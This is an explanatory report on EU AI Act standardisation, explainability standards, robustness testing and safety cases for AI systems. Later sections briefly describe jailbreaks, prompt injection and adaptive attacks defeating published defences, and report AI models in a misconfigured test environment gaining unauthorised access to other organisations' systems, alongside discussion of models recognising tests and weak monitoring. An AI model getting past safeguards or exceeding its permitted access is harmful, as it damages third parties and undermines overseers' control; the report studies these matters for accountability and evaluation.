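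A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts apply to join it through their national standards body. Commission officials attend as non-voting observers and comment on whether a draft fits the law. The finished draft then goes to public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments from anyone interested and vote. After revision, they normally hold a second, formal vote before publication. The result is a *harmonised standard*, the EU's term for a European standard adopted at the Commission's request. The Commission then assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

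Once a standard is cited, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to disprove compliance. Providers can demonstrate compliance some other way, but few are likely to want the extra work. The presumption will not help a bank with its letters to customers, however, because the request does not cover Article 86. According to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the request covers the requirements for high-risk systems, quality management and conformity assessment.

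The drafts on transparency and oversight are confidential, so this example is invented. Suppose the committee wants to implement the requirement that overseers be able to interpret a credit score correctly, and it writes, "The output shall be understandable to the overseer." This clause would probably fail the Commission's review. Under the checklist that the Commission described to the Ombudsman, a standard should not unsuitably repeat the law or leave room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and make compliance objectively verifiable.

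A stronger clause might require the provider to show 30 loan officers 20 scored applications each, ask them which scores the system had marked as unreliable, and record how many they got right. Two laboratories could run this test and compare their results. The clause would have a pass mark if it also required the officers to get nine in ten right. Choosing nine in ten rather than seven in ten would determine how many misread scores the public has to accept, even though the choice would look technical.

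Under another item on the checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company. This could count against this better clause, because loan officers' answers depend on their training as well as on what the screen shows them. A reviewer might object that the test measures the bank's staff. A clause that an inspector can check on the product alone is much easier to write, for example one requiring that the screen display a confidence level or that the manual have a chapter on limitations. A committee that is already late may well prefer such clauses. A system could then pass as transparent because the right documents exist, even if no one understands them.

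Vague clauses would be especially harmful here because providers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including credit scoring. Each provider would therefore be the first to interpret the clauses it must follow.

### Where the European standards stand

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. According to CEN-CENELEC, the original deadline was April 2025, and the new deadline, set after the Commission replaced the request in 2025, was August 2026. The committee missed the first deadline, and by July 2026 it had completed only one of the requested standards.

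Problems in the drafts caused some of the delay. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, these allow a draft to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, without the second vote.

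The completed standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that when the enquiry closed in January 2026, the draft had failed to win enough votes and the committee had 1,288 comments to deal with. The committee set aside five days in London in March for the disputed comments. The standards bodies approved the text in June, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

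EN 18286 sets out how a provider should establish and maintain procedures for managing its AI systems. A provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity for those procedures. A separate set of drafts, the "AI trustworthiness framework", numbered prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), covers whether a loan officer can interpret the score a system produces.

The committee has reorganised this series. In February 2026 the series had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government portal on standards, listed three parts, one each on logging, transparency and human oversight.

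| Subject | Draft | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Under development in July 2026; a related international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, was at enquiry until 10 February |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Under development in July 2026; the earlier combined draft had gone to the Commission before enquiry |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | Under development in July 2026; same earlier draft |
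| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Due to go to the Commission around the end of February 2026; not on Luxembourg's July list |

The missing entry leaves the status of that draft unclear. The Luxembourg list covers only major standards, so the entry could be missing even if the committee hasn't dropped accuracy and robustness.

The late standards were one reason for the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which postponed Articles 13 and 14 along with the other high-risk rules. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. JTC 21's timetable therefore helped determine when the rules apply, although lawmakers never gave it a say over that.

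If the standards are late again, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### What the international documents contain

Outside Europe, most of the work happens in a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to the Luxembourg data sheet, this committee has published 44 standards and has 48 in development. Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. This is closer to the OECD's definition than to the American consultation's, because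 people must be able to understand the explanation. But the standard's definition doesn't specify which humans, so an explanation that only a data scientist can understand might be enough.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, is the committee's main document on explainability. It identifies what different groups want from an explanation, describes the available methods, and advises on which methods suit which objectives at each stage of a system's life. A developer trying to find a fault would therefore need a different method from a customer who wants a reason. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or when agreement on a full standard is not yet possible.

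TS 6254 sets no minimum standard that explanations must meet. A bank could use it to choose a sensible method, apply that method carelessly, send customers explanations that misdescribe the model, and still truthfully say it had consulted the international guidance. But the document would help a supervisor ask why a bank had chosen a method meant for engineers when it was writing to customers.

ISO/IEC 12792, also from 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system. It defines each element and relates it to the needs of different audiences. Its main benefit is that companies that use it mean the same thing by the same heading, so a buyer can compare their disclosures. It has no pass mark either, so an organisation can fill in every heading for a model whose individual decisions nobody can explain.

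The American counterpart, NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to defining a good explanation, because it calls for reasons that are both understandable and accurate. The four principles are deliberately separate, so a system that always gave the same false reason for its refusals would satisfy the principle of giving reasons but fail the one on accuracy.

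Phillips and colleagues did not set a threshold for any of the four. They expected the right measure to vary with the audience and the purpose, which is reasonable, since people need a different explanation from a system that scores prisoners for parole than from a film recommender. This is a reason not to set a single threshold for all uses, but it leaves open whether a standard for one use, such as consumer credit, could set its own.

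### How far a global standard exists

Two intergovernmental instruments sit above these technical documents. The OECD's AI principles date from 2019, and governments revised them in 2024. They are not binding, but more than 40 governments have endorsed them, and the G20 countries drew on them for their own principles in 2019. The OECD principles place "transparency and explainability" next to "robustness, security and safety", and many national policies now use similar wording.

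The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, the UK and the US were among the first to sign. The treaty binds only those that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to take effect. Its parties must have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks. Where a system can significantly affect human rights, people must also be able to get enough information to contest decisions based substantially on it.

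That last duty resembles the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, because it ties the amount of information to what the person needs to object. But each state decides how to meet the duty, and has considerable freedom over how it applies the treaty to private companies. A refused applicant in one country could get a full account of her score while a refused applicant in another gets a general notice, and both governments could believe that they comply.

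So there is a global vocabulary, with some disagreements over its meaning, and broad agreement on aims, but no global test of whether a system is explainable. Even where a detailed international standard exists, regulators may not accept it. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found it unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because the two use the term "risk" differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard anyway, but following it will not lead regulators to presume that a company complies with the Act.

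TS 6254 would fare worse than ISO/IEC 42001 because it offers guidance, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 at least contains requirements that an auditor can check. European experts can borrow TS 6254's terms and catalogue of methods, but they will have to write the requirements themselves.

### The dispute over who decides

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies business lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The EU's Court of Justice had held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and had found in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) an overriding public interest in access to them. The group argued from these judgments that people should also be able to find out who writes the standards and what they say in meetings. It asked for disclosure of experts' affiliations,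 consultants' clients, minutes and working documents. It also said large technology companies had too many seats.

The Commission answered that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure comes from the committee's survey in spring 2025. According to ETUC, 146 of 195 eligible participants responded, and their answers may not be representative. A consultant who works for a technology company might also well choose "independent", and undisclosed clients were one of the group's main complaints. The Commission has no official figures of its own. On the committee's online platform, even officials can see only which national body appointed an expert.

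A headcount would be a poor measure of influence, because the work takes years and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting. The EU tries to compensate by funding organisations that represent other interests. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and ETUC about €366,000. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and a small-business organisation chairs the group that wrote EN 18286. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. It also points out, fairly, that industry has a role because turning legal duties into technical specifications requires people who know how the systems work.

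Its defence of confidentiality is weaker. Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, working documents should not leave the organisations involved. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes should not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) described transparency as a key principle of standard-setting. A year later the Commission told the Ombudsman that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry and to extra efforts such as a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

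The Commission also rejected applying its expert-group rules to the committee, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers. That is a good reason not to adopt the ban, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, since a committee can publish the name of an engineer's employer and let the engineer stay. The Commission's only comment on publication was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

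Standards bodies sell their documents as part of that model. The German standards body DIN (2026) lists the March 2026 edition of draft EN 18286 from €149.80. Some national bodies let people read drafts online for free during an enquiry, and under the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment the Commission has to disclose a standard once it is part of EU law. Free access is therefore most secure after the text is final, when a consumer group can no longer change it.

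In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had never ruled on access to minutes and lists of participants, and asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. She closed the inquiry on 25 November. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records a finding of no maladministration and credits the Commission with holding the standards bodies to account and reviewing the substance of their work. It also encourages the Commission to press those bodies for more transparent procedures and makes a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman publicised that request two days after closing the inquiry, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

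The Ombudsman cannot compel anyone, but the Commission has some leverage. It helps to fund the standards bodies, and its request already requires them to report every six months on how they involve different interests. The Commission could ask them to include affiliations and meeting summaries in those reports. At present, outsiders can learn that the draft of EN 18286 attracted 1,288 comments and that a revised text passed a few months later, but they cannot trace whose comments changed it. The same will be true of the drafts on transparency and human oversight, in which the committee has to decide how much a loan officer must be able to understand.

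## How can robustness and safety be specified and tested?

A loan officer also needs to know whether a typo in the applicant's income would have changed the score. Article 15 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their systems must perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and withstand outsiders' attempts to manipulate them.

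The article contains no threshold, metric or test. It requires the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks, and the European standard that should supply the detail is still unfinished. Until it is finished, each provider has to decide which disturbances its system must withstand, how much its performance may drop under them, and how to measure that drop.

### What Article 15 leaves open

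Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the terms in Article 15 of the Act with those of machine learning research and found several of them unclear. "Appropriate" suggests that a provider may weigh robustness against other aims, while "as resilient as possible" suggests that it must go as far as the technology allows. Suppose a provider could halve the number of credit scores distorted by typing errors, but only by making the model slightly worse at predicting default. An "appropriate" level of robustness might let the provider leave the model alone, but "as resilient as possible" might require the change, even though it would reduce the accuracy that the same article requires.

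The article also sets no tolerance for "consistently". Nobody would object to an error rate that moves between 7.9% and 8.1% from month to month, but it is unclear how much wider the range could become.

The legal duty applies to the AI system, but most researchers test the model. A fragile model can be part of a robust system if the software detects unusual applications and sends them to a person. Article 15 expressly allows backup and fail-safe plans. A provider that relies on such a plan should test whether the software detects unusual applications, because the person never sees the ones it misses.

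An engineer could test a system against a requirement like this hypothetical one: "When a data-entry error changes the stated income by up to 2%, the decision shall change in no more than 1 in 200 applications, measured on 10,000 applications from the past year."

### Noise, shift and attack

That requirement covers only ordinary noise. A credit model must also handle changes in who applies, and people who try to deceive it. Each condition needs its own metric, as the invented results below illustrate.

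| Condition | Example | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: accidental, everyday disturbance | Clerks mistype figures or leave fields empty | Share of decisions that change when a tester adds such errors | 40 of 10,000 decisions, or 0.4% |
| Distribution shift: a different population or setting | A bank that trained its model on salaried staff starts lending to the self-employed | Error rate on the new group minus error rate on the old one | 14% − 8% = 6 percentage points |
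| Attack: a deliberate search for an input that produces a wrong output | A fraudster adjusts an application until the model approves it | Share of cases the model still gets right under the most damaging change a tester can find, within a set limit | 61%, against 92% without an attack |

Good performance on inputs with random errors is weak evidence that a system can withstand attacks. Typing errors occur at random and most do little damage, whereas an attacker searches for the rare change that makes the system fail.

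Distribution shift can change a system's overall results even if the system treats every individual as before. A draft standard that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment uses the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women. If it misunderstands 5% of men's sentences and 10% of women's, its overall error rate is 7.5%. For a customer with four women among every five speakers, the rate would be 9%, so the provider's published figure would be wrong for that customer.

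Lawyers and engineers also classify attacks differently. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as placing accidental disturbances under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity, whereas the ISO/IEC draft includes resistance to attack within robustness. A buyer who sees a single "robustness" figure in a manual should therefore find out whether the system was tested against attacks.

### Empirical, formal and statistical methods

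The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 overview, divides the assessment methods into empirical, formal and statistical. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, and the draft described above is Part 3, on statistical methods.

*Empirical* assessment means trying the system in realistic conditions and having experts judge how well it performs. A bank might run a new model alongside its loan officers for three months and review every case where their decisions differ. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to specify, but the result depends on which experts took part and which situations arose during the trial.

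*Formal* assessment proves a property for every input in a defined range. For example, a program can hold an applicant's other details fixed and pass all incomes between €29,000 and €31,000 through the network together, layer by layer, to calculate upper and lower limits on the score. If the lower limit is above the pass mark, no income in the range leads to a refusal. If the pass mark falls between the limits, the network may have a real weakness, or the limits may be wider than the range of scores it can actually produce. The proof covers only this applicant and this range of incomes, and the computing power needed rises quickly for large networks.

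*Statistical* assessment tests a sample and estimates how the system behaves across a much wider set of conditions. It can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. The results depend heavily on the sample, so for some tests the ISO/IEC draft recommends pairs of cases that differ only in the condition of interest, such as the same sentence recorded with and without background noise.

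The draft requires developers to define the conditions of use, choose thresholds before the assessment and justify them, but it sets no thresholds itself. A developer that has no threshold at the start may set one during development based on the model's baseline performance, which makes it easy to choose one that the model already meets. Measuring only the drop in performance can also mislead, because a model that is right 60% of the time in normal conditions and 59% in bad ones would count as very robust.

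The draft calls for a new assessment when a developer moves a network to different hardware, because even a change in how the machine rounds numbers can affect robustness. Organisations must also collect fresh data during use and test the network against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

### A worked robustness certificate

*Randomised smoothing* combines a mathematical proof with statistical sampling to certify how far an attacker can alter an input without changing the model's answer. Each certificate covers one input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sets out the standard form of the method.

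The method begins with an ordinary classifier, for example one that labels photographs. Instead of classifying a photograph once, the computer makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and its standard deviation, σ, sets how strong it is. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label and pB the share that receive the runner-up. The winning label then cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

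R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.9 corresponds to +1.28 and a share of 0.1 to −1.28. With σ = 0.5, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. An attacker who alters the photograph moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the votes can change only gradually. An alteration of size d can lower the winner's position on the bell curve and raise the runner-up's by at most d/σ each. In the example, the two positions meet when 1.28 − d/0.5 = −1.28 + d/0.5, which gives d = 0.64 again.

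R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the attacker could change one value by almost 0.64. If the attacker instead changes all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph equally, each can change by less than half of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

The computer has to estimate pA from a sample of noisy copies. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies receive the winning label, a cautious estimate at 99.9% confidence is about 0.897, and the certified radius falls to about 0.63. Adding more noise can increase the radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and certified against changes smaller than 0.5 on 49% of the test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

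The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to the input, but not that the answer is right. It does not protect the original classifier when used without the noise and voting. It also does not cover larger changes, such as turning the photograph on its side, or use on a different population.

In credit scoring, a decision that stays the same when the inputs change may be undesirable. Suppose an engineer scales each input so that one unit is one standard deviation, which for income is €20,000. A radius of 0.64 would then mean that an extra €12,800 of income could not change the decision. This protects well against typing errors, but an applicant who really earned €12,800 more would have reason to object.

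### Language models

Smoothing relies on a meaningful distance between inputs, and text has no obvious one. Counting changed words doesn't work, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase may change every word and preserve it. Testers of language models therefore mostly search for failures. They try to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse (a jailbreak), or they hide instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for a user (prompt injection).

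The usual metric is the attack success rate, which means little unless testers also report how much effort the attacks took. If a single attempt works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Weak tests can make a defence look more robust than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences. The attack success rates originally reported were near zero for most of them, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. The original tests had used attacks that were not adapted to the defence, which real attackers have no reason to use.

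Some developers have made their models' safeguards much harder to get around. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. A regulator could measure robustness by the hours of skilled work an attack takes, but it would have to repeat the test as attackers improve and begin to use AI.

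### Safety as tolerable risk

A robust system can still be dangerous, for example if it makes the same harmful mistake in all conditions. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which standards committees use when they write about safety, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Whether a risk is tolerable depends on context and on society's current values, so laboratory measurements alone cannot establish that a system is safe.

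The draft European standard prEN 18228, published for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), sets out a risk management procedure for providers. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. For example, a provider could apply it to a hypothetical AI system that sorts hospital scans so that radiologists see the most urgent first.

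The *hazard* is that the system ranks an urgent scan as routine. The *severity* is high, because a patient with a collapsed lung could die waiting. To estimate the *likelihood*, suppose the system misranks 1 urgent scan in 1,000 and staff fail to notice in time in 1 of every 10 such cases. Then 1 urgent scan in 10,000 leads to harm. As a *control*, the hospital has a radiologist glance at every scan within an hour, after which staff miss 1 misranked scan in 100. The *residual risk*, which remains after the control, is 1 in 100,000 urgent scans.

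A hospital with 5,000 urgent scans a year would expect one such case in 20 years and might well find that tolerable. A provider that sells the system to 200 similar hospitals would expect ten a year across all of them. The risk therefore looks quite different depending on whether the criterion applies to each hospital or to the product.

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is understandable in a standard that has to cover both hospital scans and job applications, but it means the company selling the product first decides how much harm the public should tolerate. Probability and severity are also harder to apply to fundamental rights. A provider can count unfair refusals, but there is no agreed unit for how bad each one is. The draft has an informative, non-binding annex on acceptability criteria for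 such cases.

Engineers in *functional safety* have more experience with numerical targets. They work on systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as an automatic brake. Their main standard, IEC 61508, sets levels of reliability. At the highest level, a safety function that is rarely needed must fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed. The standard also relies on engineers specifying and reviewing how the software works, which they cannot do in the usual way for a neural network.

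ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, classifies AI technology by how far existing functional safety standards can be applied to it. Class I technology can meet those standards. For Class II, engineers need additional methods to show that the technology has the required properties. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One common solution is to keep AI out of the final safeguard. For example, a neural network might steer a warehouse robot while a simple sensor cuts the power whenever a person comes within a metre. Engineers can then verify the sensor with ordinary methods, even though nobody can interpret the network.

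### What 3,000 successes show

If nobody can inspect the network, a provider may have to rely on a long run of successful tests. Suppose it runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The provider can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three".

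Even after 3,000 trials without a failure, a system that makes a million decisions a year could fail almost 1,000 times and still be within the bound. A single failure in those trials would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%. To support the strictest IEC 61508 level in this way, the provider would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 scans come from 300 patients with ten scans each, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, and the bound could be closer to 1%. Testers must also recognise failures, because the bound doubles if they notice only half of them.

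Above all, the trials have to resemble actual use. Testing a system on adults, for example, gives little evidence of how it will perform on children. The bound also doesn't cover attacks, because attackers choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the AI company ran into several of these problems that year. Its Claude models were taking tests of hacking skill and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. The test environment was meant to be sealed, but a partner had misconfigured it, and the models were connected to the real internet. In four cases they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

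Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and staff discovered a fourth incident in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. A failure rate calculated over all 481 million transcripts would be misleadingly low, because most of them showed no sign of the internet access that made the incidents possible.

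### Safety cases for frontier models

Safety is harder to test in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because developers want to rule out rare catastrophes that no one can safely stage, and because a model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Some developers have borrowed the *safety case* from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Each test result is one piece of evidence for a specific claim in the argument, and a reviewer can look for the weakest claim.

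*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of a developer assessing the risk from its own models. It concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that pursue aims the developer did not intend, was "very low, but not fully negligible".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more elaborate argument about the same danger. Its eight main claims include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four claims support the second of these, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Two of the four support only "somewhat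 unlikely", and the other two support only "unlikely".

Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four lines of evidence would wrongly reassure Anthropic 3 times in 10. If the mistakes were independent, all four would be wrong together less than 1% of the time. If one blind spot affected them all, the figure could be as high as 30%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be a shared weakness of this kind.

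METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

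The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement, because the argument that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe has to be made again for each more capable model, and at some point it will fail. Safety would then depend on the safeguards, which the reviewers were reluctant to rely on.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, reports that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. It also reports that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. An estimate of residual risk that assumes a control is working is wrong for as long as the control is off.

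METR's earlier reviews had found similar weaknesses. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident, but found some of the supporting claims weak. Relying on incident-free use is a version of the zero-failure test, and it provides little evidence about harm that takes longer to appear. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about AI that automates research in May, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

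### Who checks the safety case

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning behind such conclusions on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk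 from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That makes the reviewer's independence more important. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for financial auditors applied to it. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR disclosed the ties itself, and its published criticism suggests that the ties haven't made it deferential. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer has little power to insist on anything if the company can dismiss it.

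Gyges was responding to a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. He compared the evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, although a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Assessing several companies together has some precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

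Even with full access, an outside reviewer needs criteria for judging the company. A financial auditor compares accounts with published accounting rules. An AI auditor who has only the company's own criteria can confirm that the company did what it promised, but not that the promise was strict enough. Published standards could partly solve this problem if they specified what evidence a company must produce, as well as which teams and procedures it must have.

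### What explanations add to the evidence

Explanations can help auditors and engineers decide what to test. If an explanation suggests that a classifier mistakes dogs for wolves because of snow, a tester could take pictures of dogs, replace the grass with snow while leaving the dogs unchanged, and count how often the label switches to "wolf". This would test whether the explanation is right and measure how much the snow affects the label.

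Explanations can also help identify which shifts in use to test for. If an explanation suggests that a credit model relies heavily on whether people apply by phone or at a branch, the bank knows that closing branches could disrupt its scores and can test for this beforehand. Without the explanation, the bank might discover the problem only when borrowers default the next year.

Explanations of individual outputs are a poor substitute for testing. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods includes a property called "relevance", which concerns how much each part of the input influences the output. It warns that such an analysis is valid only for a single input and that results may vary widely between inputs. A person also has to interpret each result, so generalising from them can amplify that person's bias. Reasonable explanations for fifty loan decisions therefore don't show that the model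 will decide the next one reasonably.

A safety case may also need to explain a failure after it happens, because the right control depends on the cause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over the hacking incidents in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, objected that Anthropic had told Congress they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and had later retreated from this. If the misconfiguration was the whole cause, checking the network before each test would be enough. But if the models would have carried on even after realising that the systems were real, they would still be dangerous wherever they have internet access for ordinary work.

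## How are explanations of a model's decision produced?

A bank that uses a model to refuse an application can explain the refusal most directly if people can read the model, because the explanation is then a description of what the model did. If the model is too complex to read, the bank has to use a second method to produce a post hoc explanation, and the common methods can give quite different accounts of the same refusal.

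### Models that people can read

A short decision tree for loans might contain two rules. The bank refuses applicants whose debts exceed half their yearly income. It refuses the others only if they have missed more than three payments in the past three years. The bank can tell an applicant who fails the first rule, "We refused your application because your debts are more than half your yearly income." This explanation is short and completely faithful, because the model used nothing else in her case.

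A points score adds up the points an applicant earns on each criterion. It might award 20 points for an income above €30,000, 15 for two years in the same job and 15 for a clean payment record, with a pass mark of 35. An applicant who has the table of points can redo the sum.

A *generalised additive model* replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input:

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(missed payments)

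Here b is a starting value, and each f is a curve fitted to past data. The income curve might climb steeply up to €30,000 and then flatten. A loan officer can find the applicant's place on each curve, read off the three numbers and add them.

The ICO's *Task 3*, part of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, lists 11 types of model as broadly interpretable, including these, and four as broadly "black box". The interpretable label has conditions, and the guidance gives three properties that make regression models easy to read. *Linearity* means that each extra euro of income has the same effect on the score, *monotonicity* means that more income always moves the score in the same direction, and *sparsity* means that the model has few inputs. An additive model is not linear, but it can still be monotonic and sparse.

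Decision trees also become harder to understand as they grow. A tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight endings, while one with 20 levels can have more than a million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. A bank could still print the 20 answers that led to one refusal, but few customers would follow them.

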